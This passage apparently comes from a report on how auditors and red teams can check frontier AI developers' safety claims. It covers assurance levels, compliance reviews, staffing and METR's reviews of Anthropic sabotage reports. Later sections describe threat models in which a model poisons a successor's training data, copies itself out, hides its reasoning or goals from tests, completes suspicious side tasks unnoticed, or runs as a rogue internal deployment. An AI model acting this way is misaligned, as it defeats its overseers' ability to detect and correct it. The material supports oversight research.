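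Whether 5% is good enough depends on the claim. Here it means up to 99 of the 2,000 records might be wrong. The company reported 820 successes, a score of 41%. In the worst case, all 99 errors would be successes recorded as failures, and the true score would be about 46%, still below the threshold. If the company had reported 47%, the same number of errors could have raised the score to 52%, and the auditors would have needed a larger sample.

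The calculation works only if the auditors choose the records at random. Auditors often pick suspicious or high-risk items instead, which can be a better way to find a problem, but the PCAOB warns that they can't project the results from those items to the rest. If the company picks the 59 records, a clean result is even weaker evidence.

A more serious difficulty is that auditors cannot find a missing run by sampling the list it is missing from. To check that the list is complete, they have to start from a separate record and trace it back to the list. For example, they might take the computing bill for the testing period and ask what each job was for. If 2,000 runs should have used about 6,000 hours of processor time and the company paid for 9,000, the company needs to account for the remaining 3,000. The extra hours may have an innocent explanation, such as a crashed batch that the team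 repeated, or they may come from unlisted runs that used better prompts and scored higher.

### Where the auditors need a new test

The records can show how hard the company tried, because they contain the prompts, the tools the model could use, the hours staff spent and the point at which they stopped. Specialists can compare these with known methods and may find obvious gaps. For example, the testers may have given the model one attempt at each task when an attacker could make a hundred. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a methodology review and recommends that reviewers also ask whether the tasks measure the right thing. For example, a test meant to show whether a model could help make a biological weapon may only measure general knowledge of microbiology.

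An auditor can't tell from the records how well the model would have done with a better team, because nobody has tried that yet.

Repeating the company's own test catches only some problems. The Frontier Model Forum reports that replication often reveals coding errors in the original test, biased scoring, or results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt. It suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. But auditors who rerun the same prompts with the same tools will probably get something near 41% again, because they have also copied the weak elicitation.

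The auditors therefore need a new attack on the model, with different methods and a substantial budget, and they can hire a red team to carry it out. In Shlegeris's terms, they have run out of existing facts to analyse and have to generate a new one. The IAASB lets auditors use outside experts, but the auditors must judge the experts' competence and objectivity and remain fully responsible for the conclusion.

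If the red team gets the model to score 55%, the company's elicitation was inadequate and the model is over the 50% threshold. If it gets only 43%, the claim looks more credible, but a third team might get a higher score. Good records can largely settle the first four conditions, but for elicitation the auditors can only report how much effort has failed to push the score above 50%.

### Weighing the evidence and stating a conclusion

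Evidence often conflicts. For example, an engineer may say the safeguards were off, while the transcripts contain dozens of refusals. The IAASB requires auditors to consider all relevant evidence, whether it supports or contradicts the claim, and to do more work if two sources conflict. They must also keep records that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what they did, what they found and why they reached their conclusion.

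The kind of assurance auditors agree to give determines how certain they must be. For reasonable assurance, they reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and state a positive opinion, such as "the statement is accurate in all material respects". For limited assurance, they accept a higher risk and do less work. They may rely more on interviews and broad comparisons, examine fewer records, and do little or no testing of the company's controls. They report only whether they found anything that makes them believe the statement is materially wrong.

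*Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025), written by IAASB staff to accompany a newer standard for sustainability reports, explains the difference between reasonable and limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is "high but not an absolute level", and an ordinary audit of a company's accounts provides it. Limited assurance is substantially lower but should still be high enough to be meaningful to the reader.

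Readers can easily mistake "we found nothing wrong" for "nothing is wrong", so auditors who give limited assurance have to state in the report that they did less work and that the assurance is substantially lower as a result. If they come across something that suggests a material error, the IAASB requires them to keep investigating until they can say whether the error is likely, even though they promised only limited assurance.

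Auditors who can't give a clean conclusion have three options. They give a qualified conclusion if they accept the statement "except for" a particular matter, an adverse conclusion if they reject it, and a disclaimer if they couldn't get enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

For the invented claim, the auditors might give reasonable assurance about the version, the safeguards and the date of the threshold. They might give only limited assurance that the company reported all its runs, because they relied partly on its explanation of the computing bill. If they had no red team, they would have to qualify the report, since they could not establish whether the elicitation was adequate. A customer or regulator would find this report much more useful than a more impressive headline saying that independent auditors had confirmed the company's safety test, because the report shows which question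 is still open.

### Four levels of trust in the company

Limited and reasonable assurance describe how sure auditors are, but accountants developed them for companies whose records follow long-established rules. Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI needs a finer scale that deals explicitly with deception. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how long the audit lasts, what the auditors can see and what they have to take on trust.

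| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks, at most a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with some filters off; a few internal documents about the audited system | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; safety cases; interviews across several teams | That the samples are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them |
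| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company's computing infrastructure; inspections at short notice; several audit teams chosen independently of each other | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography |

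At AAL-1, auditors could run their own dangerous-capability tests on the hypothetical company's model, but they would mostly have to accept the company's account of its earlier runs. An auditor at this level might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a capability. This has the same negative form as a limited-assurance conclusion.

At AAL-2, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's tests. They would also compare statistical patterns in the model's output to confirm that the model they examined is the one in public use. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at this level to catch sloppiness and selective reporting of good results, but not a long-running effort to conceal something.

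This matters for the condition that the company reported all its runs. AAL-3 auditors should detect most concealment, including any major undisclosed training run. But a secret series of 2,000 test runs would use far less computing power than training a model, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect even fairly small hidden jobs only at AAL-4. Comparing the reported runs with the computing bill may therefore be enough if the company is merely careless, but catching a determined liar requires the most demanding kind of audit on the scale.

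In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, given investment in common methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain.

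They don't think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons. AAL-3 auditors would need a reliable account of all the company's computing, with cryptographic evidence of which training runs took place, and automatic monitoring that detects when a model or product changes. They would also need a safe way to work with model weights and other secrets. A secure environment for this has been tested with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The organisational requirements include several accredited auditors on multi-year contracts, an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself, and funding that doesn't come from the audited company.

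AAL-4 adds checks for hardware tampering, which involve destroying sample chips to examine them. It would probably need government involvement. Brundage and colleagues modelled it partly on arms control verification, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. They guess that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments start soon.

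The scale makes it harder for a company to present three weeks of testing as a full investigation. Its weakness is that it gives a whole audit one level, although in the invented case the company's honesty and the testers' skill are separate questions. Auditors with complete access and no reason to suspect deception could still misjudge what the model can do if nobody on the team was good at eliciting its capabilities. Brundage and colleagues include more extensive red-teaming from AAL-2 upwards, but readers would learn more from a separate conclusion for each part of a claim, which the accounting standard allows, than from a single level.

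### Checking whether a company follows its own rules

Besides claims about individual tests, companies make standing promises about how they will behave. By May 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Homewood and colleagues, a group led by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), propose that outsiders regularly check whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to such checks.

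They call these checks compliance reviews. They prefer "review" to "audit" because the company chose the standard itself, and because audits tend to be more formal and give more assurance. They distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough to keep the risks down; a company can comply perfectly with a framework that isn't.

A reviewer first has to turn a developer's promises into something checkable. One option is to grade each promise as written, which takes little effort and is easy for outsiders to understand, but many promises are too vague for this. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, which Anthropic would comply with whether or not it consulted anyone. They suggest that companies instead name the conditions under which they will consult an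 expert.

Another option is to translate the framework into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures. For the objective that a safety case stays accurate after a model's release, they give five sample controls:

- two named staff members who monitor the safety case;
- a procedure for passing incidents to the engineer on call;
- a system for sorting users' feedback;
- a review of the threat model every quarter;
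- a meeting about the safety case after each release.

The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls for each objective and notes every deviation. This is much closer to ordinary auditing, and staff can follow a list of controls more easily than a general aspiration. But it costs more, and rigid controls may slow a company's response to a new risk. A company could also have every control in place and still have an inaccurate safety case, if the meetings were short and nobody asked difficult questions.

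A third method grades the maturity of a process on five levels, from reactive to optimised. For example, if a company promises to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, it is at the lowest level if it makes few or no forecasts. At the third level, which is often the target, it makes them consistently and uses them to decide how to prepare. This method encourages steady improvement, but few organisations use it to judge compliance, and Homewood and colleagues expect it to be expensive.

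The reviewer's conclusion also depends on which information the company provides. Homewood and colleagues divide the sources into four tiers:

- Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how the company means to govern itself.
- Procedural sources, such as process documents and approval emails, describe how it puts those intentions into practice.
- Operational sources include staff interviews and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a piece of work from start to finish.
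- Technical sources include evaluation results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests.

With each further tier, the reviewer can be more confident, and the company takes on more cost and a greater risk of leaks.

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three versions of a review. In the minimalist version, one of the Big Four accounting firms would read structural sources and grade the framework's promises as written, at no fixed interval. The company would publicly acknowledge the review but wouldn't have to delay any release if the reviewer found a breach. In the comprehensive version, an accounting firm would work with domain experts every year, use all four tiers of information and test a full set of controls. The company would publish a summary, share detailed results with important outsiders, and delay certain actions until it complied in key areas. An intermediate version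 would use a light set of controls, staff interviews and a firm that specialises in evaluating AI models.

The minimalist version is cheap, and a company that has never let in a reviewer might agree to it as a first step. But it would be nearly worthless as a check on the invented claim. The reviewer would see a policy requiring tests before release and perhaps board minutes saying the tests took place, but no test logs. Homewood and colleagues write that structural sources alone give limited assurance of actual compliance. Yet the public would hear only that the company had undergone an independent review, and many people would assume the review was closer to the comprehensive version.

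### What an audit misses

The invented company never claimed anything about the more capable model that its researchers use, so it could pass the audit even if that model is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues call this form of abstraction error "portfolio blindness". In another form, components that are safe separately are unsafe in combination, for instance when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat works through a long chain of tools. The rule that omissions count as misstatements doesn't help much, because a company that makes a narrow claim may leave nothing out of it.

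A developer can pass an audit as easily by having a weak standard as by behaving well. The auditors could confirm that the invented company fixed its threshold at 50% well in advance, but this doesn't make 50% safe. Perhaps a model that succeeds in 30% of the tasks already seriously helps an attacker. Somebody has to examine the threshold itself, which requires knowledge of biological weapons more than of auditing. A strict audit against a poor threshold may even do harm, since readers will tend to assume that the threshold was chosen as carefully as the audit was carried out.

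The remaining problem is that an audit report can become outdated. Under the IAASB's standard, auditors must respond if they learn of a fact that would have changed their report, but they have no duty to keep looking for such facts after the report's date. That is sensible for last year's accounts, which won't change, but an AI company may give a model a new tool, relax a filter or replace the model within days. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when one fails. They suggest examining slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and major releases and serious incidents as they happen. Automatic monitoring would cover the product's behaviour in between. Without such measures, the invented company could add a web browser to its model the week after the audit and continue to display a report that is accurate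 only for the earlier version.

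## What skills and access does each job need?

Shlegeris suspects that red-teaming and auditing take very different skills, and a comparison of the two jobs mostly supports this. The auditors of the invented safety test had to hire a red team to check the elicitation, because people who are good at tracing test logs aren't necessarily good at attacking models.

| Skill | In a red team | In an audit |
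|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Get the model to show the most it can do | Recognise when the company's testers didn't try hard enough |
| Engineering | Build test environments and attack tools | Read logs and settings, and trace a record to its origin |
| Knowledge of the harm | Choose realistic attacks and tell a useful answer from a fluent one | Judge whether the threshold and threat model make sense |
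| Inventiveness | Find attacks that nobody has listed | Think of what the company might have left out |
| Statistics | Put a bound on a failure rate | Choose a sample of records and put a bound on the errors |
| Weighing evidence | Confirm that a failure is real and repeatable | Decide which of several conflicting sources to believe |
| Interviewing | Rarely needed | Get staff to explain what the records don't cover |
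| Knowledge of how a developer works | Helps in choosing targets | Know which decisions, meetings and records to ask about |

The jobs overlap most in engineering, statistics and knowledge of the harm in question. A biologist who can recognize when a model's fluent laboratory instructions wouldn't work is valuable to a red team, and could also tell auditors whether a 50% threshold is too generous.

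Subject experts also need some understanding of AI. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) describes an AI therapy product whose developers brought in psychologists to advise them. The psychologists didn't know how generative AI works. Their questionnaires were sound in themselves, but people who received them from a chatbot were often confused or dissatisfied.

Red-teamers need much more skill at elicitation than auditors do. They have to work out whether a model would do better with another tool, a worked example or a hundred more attempts, and which of these is worth paying for. Auditors only have to recognise when too little effort was made, which is easier.

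Inventiveness is harder to hire for, and familiarity with a system can reduce it. One person Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red-teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for bugs in the training and become less creative. Another said his manager told testers to use their imagination, since the engineers would already have blocked any attack described online. That could be bad advice, because the engineers may not have blocked them all, and Microsoft's red team found that simple attacks often work.

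An auditor needs a different kind of imagination, the kind that spots gaps in a developer's argument. Suppose a developer argues in its safety case that a model can't help a novice make a weapon because the model refuses such requests and a filter catches any answer that gets through. A good auditor asks whether one trick could defeat both defences. If it could, the second defence adds much less protection than the safety case implies. Once the auditor has noticed this gap, they may need a red team to try the trick.

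Auditors also need to know how an AI developer is run. They can't ask for the minutes of the meeting that approved a release unless they know that such a meeting takes place, and they can't judge the answer "we followed the usual process" unless they know what is usual. The two jobs probably suit different temperaments as well, since a red-teamer who breaks the model has something to report right away, while an auditor who finds a discrepancy still has to find out whether it was a mistake or an attempt to mislead.

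### Red-teamers inside organisations

Even a skilled red team may have little influence over the product. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. They found the first interviewees through professional and social networks, and the rest through referrals. The interviewees included technology company employees, outside contractors and university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year.

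Eleven interviewees said that red-teaming began only after the developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then a serious finding means expensive changes and perhaps a late launch, so managers have a reason to dislike it. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders, or "blue team", win. Testers of a weather forecasting product got far enough into the system to pause its sensors. Their managers ordered them to stop the attacks, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

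The testers were often junior and outnumbered. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Some testers needed ingenuity to word their prompts but had little say in which problems they tested for. One expert, for example, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them.

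The work can also be distressing, and most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. An interviewee said managers at one company gradually moved women into testing for AI-generated pornography after male colleagues complained or left. The managers thought the women were less likely to quit.

The interviews show that hiring better testers won't help much if the company gives them the job at the last minute and can tell them to stop. They can't show how common these problems are, because they covered only seventeen people, recruited partly by referral. Most of the seventeen worked in or for the organisations whose systems they tested, and an outside red team with a good contract may have a much easier time.

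### A specialist for every role?

An auditor has to understand the work of everyone whose decisions affect safety, which is hard for a small team. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, September 2026). If nobody on the audit team has a particular developer's expertise, he says, "then that role can't be audited".

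Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because an auditor doesn't need to have trained a language model to compare two file hashes or to notice that a document is dated after the first test result. But Chiodo has a point about decisions that require judgement. If an engineer says that removing certain biology papers from the training data made the model safer, an auditor who has never prepared training data will struggle to know what to ask next.

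The cost depends on how the auditors organise the work. Suppose the invented developer has 15 distinct roles and the auditors assign one full-time specialist to each for six weeks, which makes 90 weeks of work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. That would allow about $3,300 to $6,700 per specialist per week, before the audit firm pays for computing or overheads. Many of these specialists could work for an AI company instead.

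Most of them wouldn't be needed for the full six weeks, however. If three auditors stayed throughout and the other twelve specialists came in for two weeks each, the work would total 42 person-weeks, and the same budget would allow about $7,100 to $14,300 per person per week. Mirroring the roles is therefore much more practical than mirroring the workforce, though it still means finding twelve suitable people free at the right time.

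Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that a lead auditor coordinate specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit, or that a large professional services firm form a consortium with organisations that specialise in testing AI. For companies' own internal audit teams, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists a "co-sourced" model, in which the company employs a chief audit executive and brings in outside specialists, as an alternative to hiring everyone or outsourcing everything.

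The danger of these arrangements is that nobody understands the whole audit. If the lead auditor can't judge the specialists' work, the firm is endorsing conclusions it can't check. Brundage and colleagues suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. The lead auditor would also need access to reports from any security testers the company hired separately, so that the two teams don't both overlook risks such as tampering with training data.

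An audit team that mirrors the developers may share their blind spots. IQT's *Five key lessons for auditing AI* warns against leaving audits to data scientists and machine-learning experts, many of whom are inclined to think well of AI models. So a good team would also include someone whose job has no counterpart at the developer, such as an industrial accident investigator. Chiodo's rule is best used to find gaps in a team, because a team could satisfy it and still have too few sceptics.

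### What each job needs to see

A red team mainly needs the model, in several versions and with enough computing power to attack it properly. Brundage and colleagues set the minimum at a programming interface that lets testers send large numbers of prompts. Testers also need a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests, to find out how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed. Deeper access lets them examine the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or its internal activity as it works on an answer. They may also want permission to train the model further, as someone who stole it could.

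An auditor mainly needs records, access to staff and an account of how the company made its decisions. Brundage and colleagues list records of computing use, incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and logs of decisions. Chiodo puts access to staff first. He told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them nothing. An engineer can quickly point out the few documents that matter, but the auditor still needs the full archive to check whether the engineer left any out.

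At the invented company, the red team would ask for the model file, a version without refusals, the laboratory tasks and a computing budget. The auditors would ask for the logs of all 2,000 runs, the computing bill, earlier drafts of the threshold, and interviews with the people who ran the tests and the manager who approved the release. Only the tasks and the logs would be much use to both teams. But if the auditors wanted to repeat some of the tests, they would also need much of the red team's access.

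Few outsiders had either kind of access at the end of 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users had, and the deeper experiments mainly involved government institutes. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators access comparable to what the company's own risk teams have.

Red-teamers can also benefit from what the developer knows. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) describes an assessment that Anthropic commissioned from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. To stay impartial, ARC shared few details of how it was probing the models. After seeing the results, Anthropic concluded that sharing more information beforehand would have helped ARC find concerning behaviour. Semafor calls this a third-party audit, though the work it describes is testing.

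Inside knowledge can help red-teamers, but knowing how developers trained a model may also make them less creative. A large enough team can get both benefits by fully briefing some testers and letting the others start with no inside knowledge. Auditors have no such reason to stay uninformed, and they benefit from understanding the company better as long as they don't start accepting its explanations without checking them.

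Both kinds of access carry risks for the company. A leaked model without safeguards could help criminals directly, while leaked board minutes or training methods would mostly help competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, where a "clean team" studies the other firm's secrets but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices it supplies. Some documents may be too sensitive even for that, and an AI system might summarise them for the auditors, who would then have to trust the summary.

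The company shouldn't be able to watch the tests, in case it trains its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that protect both the company's secrets and the assessor's. They also want companies to promise not to keep the test questions or train on them without the assessor's consent.

If a company refuses access, a red team can only report that part of the system went untested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further and draw an adverse inference when the company has no good reason for refusing, as accounting standards already allow. If the hypothetical company won't show its auditors its computing bill, they don't have to assume the missing runs were harmless.

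### What AI can take over

AI can do some of the work in both jobs, but most of the evidence concerns red-teaming. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) defines AI auditing as systematically probing a system with varied inputs to uncover failures, and treats red-teaming as one form of it. Its "auditors" are therefore testers who don't check developers' claims. The researchers divided a test into six tasks after 15 sessions with industry practitioners.

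| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Think of attacks | AI suggests them, a person chooses |
| Read each reply and decide what to try next | A person |
| Spot possible failures | AI flags them, a person confirms |
| Write the report | AI drafts it, a person edits |
| Group the findings of many testers | AI |
| Decide which findings matter | A person |

They then asked 71 students, most of whom had never done any red-teaming, to attack a shopping assistant for 12 minutes with this help and 12 minutes without it. About half had the AI help first. With the help, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the average number of kinds of attack each student tried rose from 2.5 to 3.3. But 35 of the 71 students had no success with or without it.

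These figures may overstate the improvement, because the students decided for themselves what counted as a success and had an AI pointing out failures in only one of the two conditions. That AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 replies. The students entered the same category of failure as the AI for 264 of those 275, but counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful. They seem to have accepted the AI's categories much more readily than its judgment that a reply contained a failure.

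The reports are more worrying, because students submitted 150 of the 160 AI drafts without changing a word. The AI-assisted reports were also more than three times as long as the others, so a reader might well have thought they were more careful work. One student admitted to not spending much time thinking about the AI's reports. Students in a 12-minute exercise have less reason to be careful than professionals whose names are on the report, but professionals also face pressure to accept a decent draft.

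Suggested attacks had a milder effect. They helped those who didn't know where to start, but six students said the examples narrowed their own ideas. Four industry practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed afterwards wanted to know how up to date the AI's attacks were and whether they could replay a successful attack after a fix. One said the job is now "to manage the red teaming agents" rather than to attack. That may be true at some companies, but most of the people whom Ren and colleagues interviewed a year earlier avoided automated tools, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

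The best comparison for evidence analysis comes from accounting. ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* describes a trial in which the accounting firm KPMG had 100 AI agents review a large company's financial statements alongside its human auditors. KPMG's UK head of audit said the agents went deeper and sometimes asked better questions. But people had to tell the agents what to do, supply data from earlier audits, check the work and sign off the results, and an accountant had to step in when an agent failed on a regulatory point. This account comes from KPMG, which hopes to sell audits of this kind.

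AI might also let auditors check every record instead of a sample. Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member who now works for an AI-focused audit firm, says in The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill* that her firm already does this with clients' transactions. Her biggest concerns about the approach are AI hallucinations and people's readiness to accept a system's output.

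In the invented audit, an AI could read all 2,000 test records, where the human auditors sampled 59. If it reported no exceptions, the auditors would learn no more by rechecking 59 random records by hand than they did from their original sample. To learn more from the AI's result, they need to know how often it misses errors. They could test this by planting 59 false records among the real ones. If the AI catches all 59, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of errors of that kind. A clean result for the 2,000 real records would then be good evidence that they contain no such errors.

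The AI might still miss a kind of error that the auditors didn't think to plant. Someone also has to think of asking for the computing bill to look for missing runs, and at present an experienced auditor is more likely to do that.

### Finding and accrediting people

In December 2023 Semafor reported that there were only a handful of reputable AI auditing firms and no agreed rules for their work. The new International Association of Algorithmic Auditors planned a code of conduct, training courses and eventually a certification programme. Since then, the professional body ISACA has introduced an Advanced in AI Audit certificate for qualified IT auditors. According to *The AI auditor has arrived* (2026), it covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. Those subjects are useful for checking a company's controls, but training in them is no evidence that the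 holder could judge a biological weapons test.

Brundage and colleagues recommended an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors in January 2026. Applicants would first show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add endorsements in specialities such as testing capabilities, cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work under an accredited lead, so a talented red-teamer could take part without first learning to audit. In *AI Auditing* (2025), Farley and Lansang want governments to require AI audits, carried out by professional auditors to established standards, and to oversee the auditors.

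Accreditation probably suits auditors better than red-teamers. An examiner can check whether candidates know how to choose a sample or document a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Red-teamers' inventiveness is hard to measure with a written exam. A more informative test would be to give several teams the same model with a hidden flaw and see which of them find it.

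The number of qualified people is uncertain. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for regular estimates of how much auditing the field can do, which suggests that nobody had a good figure. Many of the best candidates own shares in AI companies, which would rule them out as lead auditors of those companies under the paper's proposals. Liability could shrink the supply further, because a small audit firm has good reason to turn down the most dangerous systems if a lawsuit could ruin it.

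Universities are the most promising source of new staff. Brundage and colleagues point out that many graduate students and professors already have the technical skills and could use the extra income. Training a machine-learning researcher in audit methods is probably quicker than training an accountant in machine learning, but the researcher would still have to learn to interview nervous engineers and read board minutes.

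## How have outside assessors examined AI developers so far?

METR has carried out or joined many of the closest outside examinations of AI developers since 2025. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to their models and free use of them. In some projects METR checks a company's written argument, and in others it tests unreleased models.

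### Checking Anthropic's argument about sabotage

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, argues that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". It defines sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy, and asked METR to review it independently.

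Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen. A model might poison the training data of its successors, for example, or copy itself out of the company. The case for Claude Opus 4 rested on three general claims, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took one by one:

- The model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes.
- It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex work.
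- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

METR relied on documents and answers to its questions rather than new tests, though it took into account its earlier measurements of how long a software task Opus 4 could complete. Anthropic shared the full report, a draft of an internal review, sample data from its own tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 hadn't crossed a company threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions behind the argument and interviewed key employees. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

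METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low. Its main reservation was that the model might in theory reason towards harmful ends by "instinct", without writing down anything suspicious for testers to read. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, after Anthropic had dealt with many of the others. Such improvements are a good reason to have a reviewer, but they also mean that readers saw a better argument than the one Anthropic first wrote, which they know only because METR published the earlier count.

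The public got the whole review and an edited version of Anthropic's report, but not the answers to the checklist. METR had read the passages Anthropic removed, and it also assessed how much had been cut, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the balance between the company's interests and the public's was reasonable, and whether any cut affected a point on which METR disagreed. It found the cuts justified on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred.

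METR had more doubts about the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again rated the risk very low but not negligible and made four general claims. The table gives the verdicts in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a version Anthropic shared in March.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the analysis | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own | Sufficient | Yes |
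| Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The model's limits, together with security and monitoring, make ambitious harmful actions very difficult | Significant issues | Yes |

METR accepted that Anthropic had found no evidence of dangerous goals. This is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden such goals, and METR was uncertain whether it could. METR expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR also thought Anthropic had very limited evidence about the most the model could do on its own, since the main source was a small survey of Anthropic employees.

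Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. It added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Some of the support for the conclusion therefore came from evidence that didn't exist when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, and METR sometimes changed its view as a result. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had been much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model would probably have scored lower without them. METR became slightly less worried about the model. It also became slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments, as an auditor should after learning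 of an error, whether or not the error favoured the company.

In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its argument in another report, on the risks of AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had again relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, the wording and detail of its questions, and how Anthropic interpreted the answers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, there were no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but the argument depended substantially on private evidence that readers can't see, such as internal test suites.

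These reviews are evidence analysis, and they show that an assessor can find a serious gap in an argument without attacking the model. METR's criticism in May also makes its earlier agreement more informative, because readers learn very little from a reviewer who always agrees. The weakness is that METR mostly had to believe what Anthropic told it. If employees had lied carefully and consistently in their answers, METR probably wouldn't have caught them.

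### One report on four companies

METR did both red-teaming and auditing for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers whole companies rather than single models. METR examined the danger from AI agents that developers were using internally, and had no company statement to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) names the four participants as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

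Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the unedited reasoning they write before answering. The companies also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR ran its own tests on these models and on public ones. It combined the results with the companies' information, published documents and the findings of a recent red-teaming exercise inside a company.

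METR concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge. METR needed both red-teaming and auditing to reach this conclusion about what could have happened. Tests can show what an agent is able to do, but only the company can say which systems the agent works on and who monitors it.

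METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR itself wrote the public Frontier Risk Report. Buck Shlegeris calls it "evidence-laundering" when an assessor's conclusion relies on facts that the report leaves out, though he doesn't mean the term as a criticism. He thinks METR did this only slightly, by not attributing some facts to particular companies.

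He also notes that METR deliberately made it very hard to compare the four companies. This probably made the companies more willing to take part, since a company risks less by sharing an embarrassing fact if nobody can trace the fact to it. But customers and regulators can't tell from the public report which company had the worst monitoring, so they can't press that company to improve.

### Six days at OpenAI

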